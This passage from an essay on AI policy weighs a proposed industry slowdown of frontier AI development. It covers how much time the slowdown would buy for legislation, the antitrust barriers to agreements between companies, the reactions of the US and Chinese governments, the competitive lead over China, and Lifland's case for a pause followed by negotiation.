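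A year or two is roughly the time Parliament needed to pass one major act. That much extra time would therefore help a government with a bill ready, but would do little for one still deciding whether it wanted a bill. Slower progress would also mean that AI advanced less during each month of debate. If the doubling time rose from four months to eight, a period as long as the 15 months of 1857 and 1858 would contain fewer than two doublings instead of nearly four.

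The plan depends on some of the institutions it is meant to give time to. Amodei acknowledges that some agreements between companies would face legal obstacles and need government support. Antitrust law had similarly discouraged the railways from pooling their revenue in 1917. His answer, quoted in the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, is that "passing laws can take time" and companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expressed support, but according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the governments did not. Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

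Competition with China also limits how much time the United States could gain by slowing down alone. jhallard put the American lead at about seven months in early 2026, so a slowdown of one or two years could use up the lead unless China slowed down too. Amodei hopes to protect the lead with tighter controls on chips and better defences against the theft of models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than any plausible lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, negotiate with China during the pause, and resume as slowly as it safely can if the talks fail.

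If Lifland is right about the technical problem, an extra year or two would be enough time to pass a law but not to make superintelligent AI safe. The law would still matter, because someone would need the authority to prolong the slowdown when the voluntary period ended. By then, companies that had agreed to wait a year would have spent it watching their rivals and paying for idle computers.
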